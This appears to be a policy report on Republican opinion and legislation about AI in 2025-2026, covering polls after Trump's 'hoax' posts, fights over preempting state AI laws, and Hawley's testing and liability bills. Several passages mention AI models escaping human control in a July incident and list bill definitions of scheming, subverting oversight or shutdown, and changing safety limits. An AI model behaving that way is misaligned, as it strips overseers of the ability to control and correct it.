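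Direct experience has a similar effect, and data centers are the clearest example in AI. Trump has praised them for their jobs and tax revenue. But UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed having one in their community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed it by 42% to 25%. The smaller margin is what one would expect if some of these supporters were following Trump, but he had not persuaded most of them.

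Many Republicans oppose data centers in general, so objections to having one nearby explain only part of the opposition. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers to power AI.

Opinion on data centers also changed without a lead from Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose between the spring and summer of 2026, the largest shift on any of its AI questions. Voters can see a building site or a higher electricity bill for themselves.

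Republican voters have no direct experience of losing control of AI. Most people know about the July break-ins only from companies, journalists and politicians. Trump should therefore have more influence over Republican views on loss of control than over their views on data centers.

### Why did Trump fail to persuade many supporters about vaccines?

COVID vaccines are the best-known case of Trump's supporters declining to follow him. His administration had paid for their rapid development, and he wanted credit for it. At a rally in Cullman, Alabama, in August 2021, some of the crowd booed when he recommended the vaccine and said he had taken it. That fall, the health research organization KFF found in surveys that about six in ten Republicans had taken at least one dose, compared with about nine in ten Democrats.

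Trump's advice did have some effect. In *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans vaccine endorsements from Republican leaders, including Trump. These respondents' intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% stronger than those of a neutral comparison group, and 7% stronger than those of a group that saw endorsements from Democrats.

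Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2023) measured actual vaccinations in *Counter-Stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues*. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 running YouTube advertisements made from Trump's remarks about the vaccine on Fox News in 1,014 randomly chosen counties. They estimated that the advertisements led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in all. This was very cheap, at roughly $1 for each extra vaccination, but tens of millions of adults remained unvaccinated.

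Trump took the vaccine privately in January 2021 and did not urge his supporters to do the same until after he left office, when many already had doubts. By then, popular conservative broadcasters were questioning the vaccines and Republican governors were fighting mandates, so people could refuse and still feel loyal to their party. Following Trump's advice also meant getting an injection they feared.

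Trump's message about AI faces some of the same obstacles. Republican leaders disagree, and many voters already distrust AI companies. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, found that 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, while 58% distrusted them. This distrust makes voters more willing to believe Trump when he says company leaders are exaggerating the danger, but less willing to let those companies build without new rules.

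Agreeing with Trump about AI is much easier for a voter than taking a vaccine, however, because they can decide that loss of control is a hoax without doing anything. In this respect his message is closer to what he said about COVID itself in early 2020. That February he called Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus "their new hoax". In mid-March, the Pew Research Center found that about a third of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to public health, compared with about six in ten Democrats. Trump was not the only reason for the difference, because the virus had spread first in large cities, where fewer Republicans live. But Republicans were more willing to believe that the virus was a small danger than to be vaccinated against it.

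So the vaccine case is more relevant to data centers, which Trump wants communities to accept, than to loss of control, which he wants people to stop worrying about.

### What have experiments on AI tested?

Two AI surveys used parts of Barber and Pope's design, but neither isolated Trump's influence on views about losing control of AI. Elite-cue theory concerns whether politicians make voters like a policy. Toscano and Stone's experiment with candidates tested the reverse, whether a policy makes voters like a politician.

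ARI's question about uncontrolled AI agents was closer to the subject, but the pollsters told every respondent that Trump supported safeguards. No group answered the same question without a mention of him, so the results don't show how much he influenced Republicans' agreement.

In a better experiment, researchers would tell some Republicans that Trump called the danger a hoax, tell others that he had supported safeguards against uncontrolled agents, and tell the rest nothing about him. Both statements would be true, as Barber and Pope's were. They would also need to ask about loss of control separately from terrorism and unemployment, because Trump might influence opinion on one of these and not the others.

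### How do Republicans judge Trump on AI?

The 37-point gap between Republicans' approval of Trump in general and on AI comes mostly from those without an opinion on his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 69% of Republicans with an opinion on the policy approved of it, not far below his general approval of 77%. Republicans had not rejected the policy, and many probably did not know what it was.

They disagreed with him more about priorities. The survey asked respondents whether they put safety or innovation first, and which they thought Trump put first. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety, but only 28% thought Trump prioritized it, while 42% said he prioritized innovation and 30% were not sure. At least 45% of Republicans must therefore put safety first without believing that Trump does. Since 77% approved of his performance as president, at least half must both approve of it and put safety first.

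Lenz's research suggests that the disagreement may be stable because these voters care little about AI and feel no need to bring their views into line with Trump's. Or it may be temporary, because three in ten did not know what Trump prioritized and so could not yet have followed him. The survey had only one round of interviews, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The published results don't list a sponsor or a polling company. The layout resembles that of AIPI (2026), a June survey from the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger safeguards. Demand Progress has used a similar layout, so the format doesn't show who paid for the poll. If an advocacy group paid, it had less room to influence the answers about approval than those about safety.

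Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. AIPI's June sample, also of 1,007 people, included 339 Republicans, 81% of whom approved of Trump's performance. If the September survey included about as many Republicans, the 40% approval of his AI policy had a margin of error of about seven points after weighting. Even the top of that range is 30 points below his general approval.

Trump's standing on AI had already fallen among the wider public. UMass Poll found that 57% of Americans thought he had handled the issue poorly, up seven points from March, and 23% thought he had handled it well. The poll was published on September 14, so its interviews came before that day's posts. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had dropped from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any party group. Trump promoted AI almost constantly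 during that year.

### Did the "hoax" posts change Republican opinion?

Trump's posts of September 14 are close to a natural experiment, because he took a blunt position on a known date when pollsters were already asking about AI. If Republican voters follow him closely, they should have become less worried soon afterward.

On August 28–31, two weeks before the posts, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the risks of harm from AI and whether to regulate it more. It asked about the risks again on September 18–21, when 29% of Republicans called them very serious, and about regulation again on October 2–5. But the August poll covered 1,592 adult citizens, while the later two covered 1,401 and 1,381 registered voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics. A fair comparison would have to limit the August sample to registered voters, and the 29% alone cannot show whether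 anyone changed their mind.

Even with identical samples, the polls could detect only a fairly large change. If each poll included about 530 Republicans and about half gave a particular answer, the standard error of the difference between two polls would be √(0.25/530 + 0.25/530), or 3.07 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives 6 points, and any smaller shift could plausibly be chance.

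Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which makes the results less precise and raises the smallest shift a poll can detect. The Economist/YouGov reported a margin of error of 3.5 points for its late-spring poll of 1,604 adults, while a simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of about 2.4. Applying the same ratio to the Republicans raises the smallest detectable shift from 6 points to about 8.6.

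A true shift of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, because chance would make the measured change too small the other half. The shift would have to be larger for the pollsters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For comparison, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 669 Republicans, including independents who lean toward the party, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

| Two polls of the same kind | Smallest significant shift | Shift with an 80% chance of detection |
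|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, 530 Republicans each, before weighting | 6.0 points | 8.6 points |
| The Economist/YouGov, 530 Republicans each, after weighting | 8.6 points | 12.3 points |
| AP-NORC, 669 Republicans each | 6.6 points | 9.5 points |

A real cue could easily have an effect too small for the polls to detect. If every Republican had heard about the posts and reacted as strongly as Republicans did in Barber and Pope's experiment, opinion would have moved about 15 points, and the polls would probably have shown it. If only 40% had heard, the shift would have been about 6 points, which is probably too small to show up.

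Other events also make the comparison hard to interpret. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came between the August poll and Trump's posts, and could have made Republicans more worried just before he told them not to worry. If the two effects were about equal, the polls would show no change even though Trump had influenced many people.

Trump posted about AI again on September 19, while The Economist/YouGov was interviewing voters. Stan reports that this time he blamed the "Radical Left" for the campaign against AI and said it had begun with an attack on data centers. In Zaller's terms, this was a better cue than calling the danger a hoax, because it gave Republicans reason to associate the fear with the other party. It was also easier to contradict, because Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that data center companies had dug their own grave.

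Other polling suggests that Republican demand for regulation did not collapse. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* surveyed likely voters of all parties on September 16–17 and 20, and 64% said the government needed to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March, an increase within the margin of error. A steep fall among Republicans would probably have lowered the total, unless support had risen sharply among other voters.

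Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI and 34% were more anxious than hopeful about it. Navigator works for progressives, but its 61% is close to the 58% of Republicans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer that government had done too little. Because the questions differ, the small increase doesn't show that support rose, but the two results are hard to reconcile with a large drop in between.

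Differences between pollsters can be mistaken for changes in public opinion. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on AI in the New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15. A week later, Rasmussen Reports gave Democrats a significant advantage on the same issue. Differences in samples and wording are a more likely explanation than voters changing their minds that quickly.

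Questions about speed give the best hint that Republicans did move. The share of Republicans who said AI was advancing too quickly was 12 points lower in AP-NORC's September poll than in the late-spring poll covered by YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, while the share of Democrats who said so was five points higher. Sampling error would not easily explain the Republican drop. Differences in method between the polls would normally push both parties' answers in the same direction, but the answers moved in opposite directions, as Zaller would expect when the parties' leaders disagree.

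This is still weak evidence that Trump's posts had an effect. Besides the differences in method, the change could have happened at any time in the four months between the polls. Liberals and conservatives had also moved apart on the risk of extinction since 2023, so Trump may not be the reason.

### Would a clearer message from Trump work?

Republican voters who wanted to follow Trump on loss of control of AI in September 2026 had to choose between conflicting positions. He had called the danger a hoax, but earlier in the year he had supported some safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents and signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government. If he repeated one message for months and most party leaders joined him, more voters would hear it and fewer would hear a Republican contradict it.

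Trump would probably find it easier to lead Republican voters toward AI safeguards than away from them. Most Republicans already say they want safety first, and Zaller's model predicts that people more readily accept messages that fit their existing beliefs. Those who distrust Silicon Valley would have another reason to agree. To persuade them that AI needs no outside checks, Trump would have to overcome their caution and their distrust of the companies, as he had to overcome fear of the vaccines in 2021.

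Trump could more easily persuade Republican voters that human extinction from AI is a fantasy. Most conservatives were not worried about it to begin with, and nothing in their own lives contradicts him. But voters can agree with him about extinction and still want the government to test frontier models to guard against misuse.

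## Who won the fights over blocking state AI laws?

Opponents of preemption have won each fight in Congress, and as of December 2026 no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The White House has had more success outside Congress, where it has sued Colorado, threatened other states' funding and pressed Republican legislators to drop a bill.

The fight over blocking state AI laws began in May 2025 and is the longest open conflict between the accelerationists and the populist wing. Most of the state laws at stake protected children, artists or consumers, and most Republicans who defended them gave reasons that had little to do with loss of control. The fight is therefore weaker evidence that Republicans fear AI than people often claim.

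### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress temporarily stop states from regulating AI. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea at a hearing in May 2025, where Altman told him that companies could hardly comply with 50 different sets of rules. House Republicans then added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill and passed the bill that month, before Greene and others had noticed the provision.

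Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority as long as its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would have had trouble meeting that test, so Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. A later version applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, thought far more money was at risk. Her office said in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the text held $42 billion in broadband money "hostage".

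According to a Stanford count cited by The Markup, 43 states had enacted a total of 131 AI laws since 2016. California alone had 20, and its legislature was considering 30 more.

Republican state officials led the opposition to the ban. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. In the letter, which Woolf quotes, they supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban, as did the Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters and the National Association of Evangelicals.

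Mike Davis, the legal activist who later clashed with Sacks, went on Bannon's *War Room* and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies. He also told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, while Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged him not to. Thierer thought hostility to Big Tech had decided the outcome. Many conservatives still resented social media companies for what they saw as censorship during the pandemic.

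### How did Cruz's deal with Blackburn collapse?

Cruz tried to save the ban by bargaining with Blackburn. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice, and she had long campaigned for a federal law on children's online safety. On Sunday, June 29, the two agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on both subjects. Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the result.

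The agreement lasted about a day. Critics focused on new wording that, according to Axios (2025), would have required states to prove that their exempted laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could use that test to challenge nearly any rule that cost it money, so the child safety exemption might have protected very little. Children's groups and several governors objected, and Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. On Monday she withdrew from the agreement, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". That night she joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban.

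Democrats held 47 of the Senate's 100 seats, so the amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels, and Blackburn was a fourth. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban.

The margin exaggerates how many Republicans opposed preemption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, but within weeks he told reporters that it would "absolutely" return. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it. In The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, Tillis said that China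 was not regulating AI province by province, and that a patchwork of state laws would put "a little bit of water in our gas tank".

The vote was not a clear defeat for Trump, either. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that, according to Cruz, Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement." But Trump had said nothing specific about the ban in public, and he was eager to sign the larger bill by July 4, so Republican senators could reject the ban without defying him. The result shows that a few determined Republicans could stop a measure that Sacks and the party's congressional leaders wanted, when the leaders could not spare their votes.

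### The defense bill

The next attempt came in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump got involved openly, endorsing the plan the next evening. In a post quoted in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), he demanded one federal standard, warned that China would otherwise catch up, and complained that states were forcing "Woke AI" on developers.

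DeSantis responded within hours, writing that preemption "takes away our sovereignty" and that slipping it into the defense bill was "an insult to voters", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Bannon attacked the plan on his program the next day. Democrats also opposed it, and a defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican leaders could not have passed it with only their own party's votes, even if every Republican had supported it.

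The language stayed out of the bill. In early December, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Congress had rejected preemption twice and that the White House was turning to executive action. The second defeat is better evidence of the populists' strength than the first, because they opposed a measure the president had specifically requested. But the measure never came to a recorded vote, and Democratic opposition alone might have been enough to block it.

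### What did Trump's executive order do?

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree. Preemption has to come from Congress, or from an agency using power that Congress gave it, and a court decides whether a state law conflicts with federal law. The order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on states in the ways already open to them. According to the text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these were the main steps:

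- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to some leftover broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
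- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI models change truthful answers.
- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, would draft a recommendation for Congress.

The order's exemptions for child safety and data centers, which Davis's side had wanted, limit only what Sacks and Kratsios could recommend to Congress. They don't apply to the task force, which could still sue over a child safety law.

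The only state law that Trump's order names is Colorado's 2024 act to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, which the order said might force models to give false results. The order does not mention catastrophic risk. Its closest provision is the planned disclosure standard, which would let a federal agency replace state laws that make developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

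The administration's campaign against Colorado's AI act partly succeeded. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over the act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably strengthened the case for a rewrite but do not fully explain it, since Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he first signed it and legislators had already amended it once.

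### What did Florida, Utah and other Republican states do?

Republican states had regulated AI well before the order, mostly to address harms to individuals. Besides Tennessee's law on performers' voices, Texas had passed one law to protect minors from online content that glorifies suicide and another against AI systems that produce child pornography and other sexual deepfakes, according to The Daily Signal. Preemption therefore put at risk laws that Republican governors and legislators had enacted themselves.

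DeSantis, who defended Florida's sovereignty against Washington, tried to go further. A week before Trump signed the order, he proposed what he called an AI bill of rights, which would have given parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, restricted AI therapy and protected people's names and likenesses. The state Senate passed a version in early 2026. The Florida House, also under Republican control, did not take it up during the regular session. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI to the federal government, as Trump wanted.

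The dispute in Utah was much more closely related to the risk of losing control of AI. The state had regulated AI early, with a 2024 law that made businesses disclose some uses of AI to their customers, and Governor Cox opposed federal preemption. In the 2026 session, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored the AI Transparency Act. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for handling severe risks to public safety and for protecting children, and would have shielded employees who reported dangers.

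In February, the White House told a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The legislature adjourned in March without passing it. Utah's sessions last only 45 days and many bills fail for lack of time, so the White House's opposition may not be the only reason the bill failed. Still, the bill combined child safety with frontier safety, and legislators in a Republican state with a sympathetic governor did not pass it over the administration's objection.

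Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, other states were legislating more on AI than before, with bills on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators had dropped some broader measures, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or blocked them as too hard on the industry.

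### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the recommendation the order had called for. According to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), Kratsios and Sacks made 27 recommendations in four pages.

The framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws that regulate AI development. In return, it made concessions to several of the groups that had opposed the moratorium. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) links the framework to Sacks's "5 Cs" of child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. The first three answered complaints that Blackburn, governors and parents had made in 2025. Catastrophic risk is not among the five, or among the framework's seven policy areas.

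Blackburn had published her own draft two days earlier, after Trump asked her to introduce a bill. The draft was partly consistent with her earlier opposition to the moratorium, which she had helped defeat because it gave the states nothing in exchange for their laws. When she left the deal with Cruz, she said Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state laws. Her draft and the framework had much in common, but they differed on copyright and on how far AI developers should be liable for harm.

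Republicans agreed more on the need for a national law than on its contents. A week after the release, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported disagreements over children's safety, copyright and data centers. After a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive products, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played down its importance. Kratsios hoped Congress would send Trump a bill in 2026, but it has not done so.

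### Where does preemption stand now?

The most serious bill came from outside both parties' leadership. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have created federal safety rules for frontier models and blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

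Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, liked the draft's federal rules but thought they did not justify its preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, pointed out that no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how many state laws the courts would strike down. He argued that most AI safety advocates and many child safety groups would have dropped their opposition if the draft had clearly replaced only the states' frontier safety laws.

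The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, moved in that direction. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave in place laws that protect minors and laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. Two other Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, are sponsors. The bill went to committee and has not reached the House floor.

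The agencies have only made proposals. In July the FTC asked for comment on a statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force's work had led to a court ruling that settled the matter.

The politics will change in January, when Democrats take over the House. On November 19, Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act around "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any rules that protected people more. The moratorium was meant to do the opposite, by freeing companies from the strictest states' rules. With weeks left in this Congress, the accelerationists have still not passed the law they wanted most, despite two years of a Republican House, Senate and White House.

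### Which of the threatened laws concern catastrophic risk?

Only a few state laws deal with catastrophic risk, and Democratic states passed the three main ones. All three require the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, and the Illinois law also requires outside audits.

| State measure | Party in control | Main subject | Covers catastrophic risk? |
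|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Democrats | Frontier model safety plans and incident reports | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Democrats | Much the same | Yes |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Democrats | Much the same, with audits | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Democrats | Discrimination in important decisions | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Republicans | Imitation of performers' voices | No |
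| Texas's laws on minors and deepfakes | Republicans | Self-harm content and sexual images | No |
| Utah's AI Transparency Act (failed) | Republicans | Severe risks and child safety | Yes |

None of the three Democratic laws was in force when the Senate voted on July 1, 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, New York's signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois's legislature acted in 2026. A senator who wanted to defend existing state laws was therefore defending laws on deepfakes, robocalls and children. A senator could have been defending rules on loss of control only by thinking ahead to bills that had not yet become law.

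### What do these fights show about loss of control?

Blackburn's short-lived deal is the clearest evidence of what her side was fighting for. The compromise text exempted laws on children and performers but, News From The States reported, still banned laws that regulated AI models themselves. So for about a day Blackburn, who did most to defeat the moratorium, was willing to accept a five-year ban on state rules for frontier models. She changed her mind because the burden test endangered the exemptions, not because anyone had persuaded her that states needed to guard against a model that escapes human control.

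The other leading opponents gave similar reasons. Sanders spoke of taking on Big Tech, and Hawley asked The Dispatch whether America would have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers left. Greene wrote after the vote that "humans are safe for now", but she put federalism first in the same sentence.

The coalition against the moratorium formed mainly to protect children and states' rights, but it may still have done more about loss of control than it intended. If the ban had passed, states that wanted the federal money could not have enforced laws like California's SB 53, and Congress offered nothing in their place. Defeating the ban also preserved the model for the most detailed federal proposal on frontier AI, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Bullock notes that they copied parts of it almost word for word from SB 53.

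It may not do so again, because since the summer of 2025 supporters of preemption have kept offering to spare child safety laws, first in Cruz's deal, then in the order's instructions for a bill, and then in the FRONTIER Act. Each offer makes preemption easier for governors, parents and social conservatives to accept, but leaves state laws on frontier models unprotected. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace those laws with federal duties. A bill that removed them without a replacement would be a much better test of how many Republicans care about loss of control, because members who opposed preemption to protect children or performers would have no reason to oppose it.

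## Where do Republicans in Congress stand on loss of control?

Republicans in Congress have no agreed position on loss of control. Some say the danger is real and a few have sponsored bills about it, but the leaders who decide what comes to a vote have shown little interest. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI rules, even within their own parties. Neither chamber has voted on a bill written mainly to keep AI under human control.

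### Which Republicans rejected the "hoax" claim?

In posts on September 14, 2026, Trump called AI risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Republican lawmakers who favored limits were therefore contradicting him on both points. When MS NOW asked Republicans about the posts that week, more than a dozen said they took the risks seriously. According to Raw Story's summary of the MS NOW report, most acknowledged that Trump's position should not be the party's but struggled to say what should replace it.

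The Republicans in Congress who disagreed with Trump about AI risk did not all make the same objection. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgment about voters that someone could make without fearing AI. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Both men usually support Trump, which makes their disagreement more striking, but neither is quoted describing what might go wrong.

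Tillis said "It's a real thing" and suggested that anyone who told the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana is the only member Raw Story quotes who described loss of control. He called it "The Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems might evolve into something like "an independent species", without human values, and "no longer work for us". Two weeks later, Vance dismissed a similar scenario, saying AI would not become Skynet.

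Tillis's answer also shows that a senator's view on state AI laws is a poor guide to his view on loss of control. In July 2025 he was the only senator who voted to keep the ban on state laws. Rand Paul, who helped defeat that ban, blocked a Kennedy bill on rogue AI the same week Tillis spoke to MS NOW.

Roughly one in twenty of the 270 or so Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump on the record. A canvass like this can't show how many disagree in total, because reporters hear most from people who are willing to talk. Tillis, for example, is retiring and had little to lose by contradicting the president. Other members may have agreed with Tillis and kept quiet, so the true number could be much higher.

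House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by interpreting the posts more narrowly. He said the media had worked itself up over a catastrophe 49 days before an election, and that Trump was only telling people "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That claim is easier to defend, since even Hubinger's estimate of an above 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is consistent with survival being more likely. But Johnson left out that Trump had also called AI "taking over the World" a hoax, and people could lose control of AI without all dying.

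### Who called the warnings a money grab?

Cruz told Raw Story the following week that he had seen "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using government to gain profits that a company could not earn by competing. Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing a year earlier.

Senator Rick Scott of Florida agreed. He said that when he was governor, businesses that asked him to regulate them really wanted protection from competition. He also said that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. This is a fair challenge to researchers who warn of extinction and keep working, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the technology is. A researcher could believe the warning and keep working because rivals would build it anyway.

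Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He opposed slowing down because China was not slowing down, but he still wanted companies to focus their engineering on making AI safe.

These three were also chosen by a reporter walking the halls of the Capitol, so they are no better a sample than MS NOW's. But Cruz's opinion matters more than the others' because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, where the most detailed Republican-sponsored bill on loss of control has been since September 2025.

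### What would Hawley's testing bill do?

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that bill almost ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to limit it to frontier models. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

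The department's testers would attack each model's safeguards as skilled criminals might, and estimate how likely it was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term includes attacks on critical infrastructure, use by foreign adversaries, serious damage to the labor market, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

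- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts the means of overseeing it or shutting it down
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

This is much broader than the usual meaning of losing control, because any one item is enough, even if people can still stop the system. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French. It would certainly include what OpenAI's models did in July.

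The breadth matters less because the bill only tells testers what to look for and does not punish developers for such behavior. Developers face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refuse to take part in the program or release a model without taking part. A model does not have to pass the tests, so a developer could release one the day after the department reported that it was likely to escape. Bannon and the other signers of the May 2026 letter went further and wanted government approval before deployment. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and said the country needed something to track the national security risks.

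The bill has two weaknesses as a safeguard against escapes. First, its ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so it would not stop a company from running a dangerous model internally, as OpenAI was doing in July. The developer would still have to participate in the program and answer the department's requests, which might reveal a problem earlier. Second, the bill's computing threshold could miss some frontier models, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations as training methods improve. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

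The bill's largest effect might come later. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill lists nationalization as one of them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

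S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page, showed no further action by June 2026 and only two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee. Fourteen Republicans on the committee had not cosponsored it. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Solender quotes their argument that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

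### Who would pay for a rogue agent's attack?

Hawley's second bill, which he announced on September 29, 2026, deals with the aftermath of an attack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported two days later that he had introduced it with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would make developers liable for recklessly designing an AI agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. According to Roll Call, Hawley says it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user that deploys an agent to commit crimes.

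Courts would do most of the enforcement, so the bill would not need a new agency or a list of approved models. That should make it easier for conservatives to accept than S. 2938. It would also avoid the computing threshold, because liability would depend on the damage a model caused rather than the number of operations used to train it.

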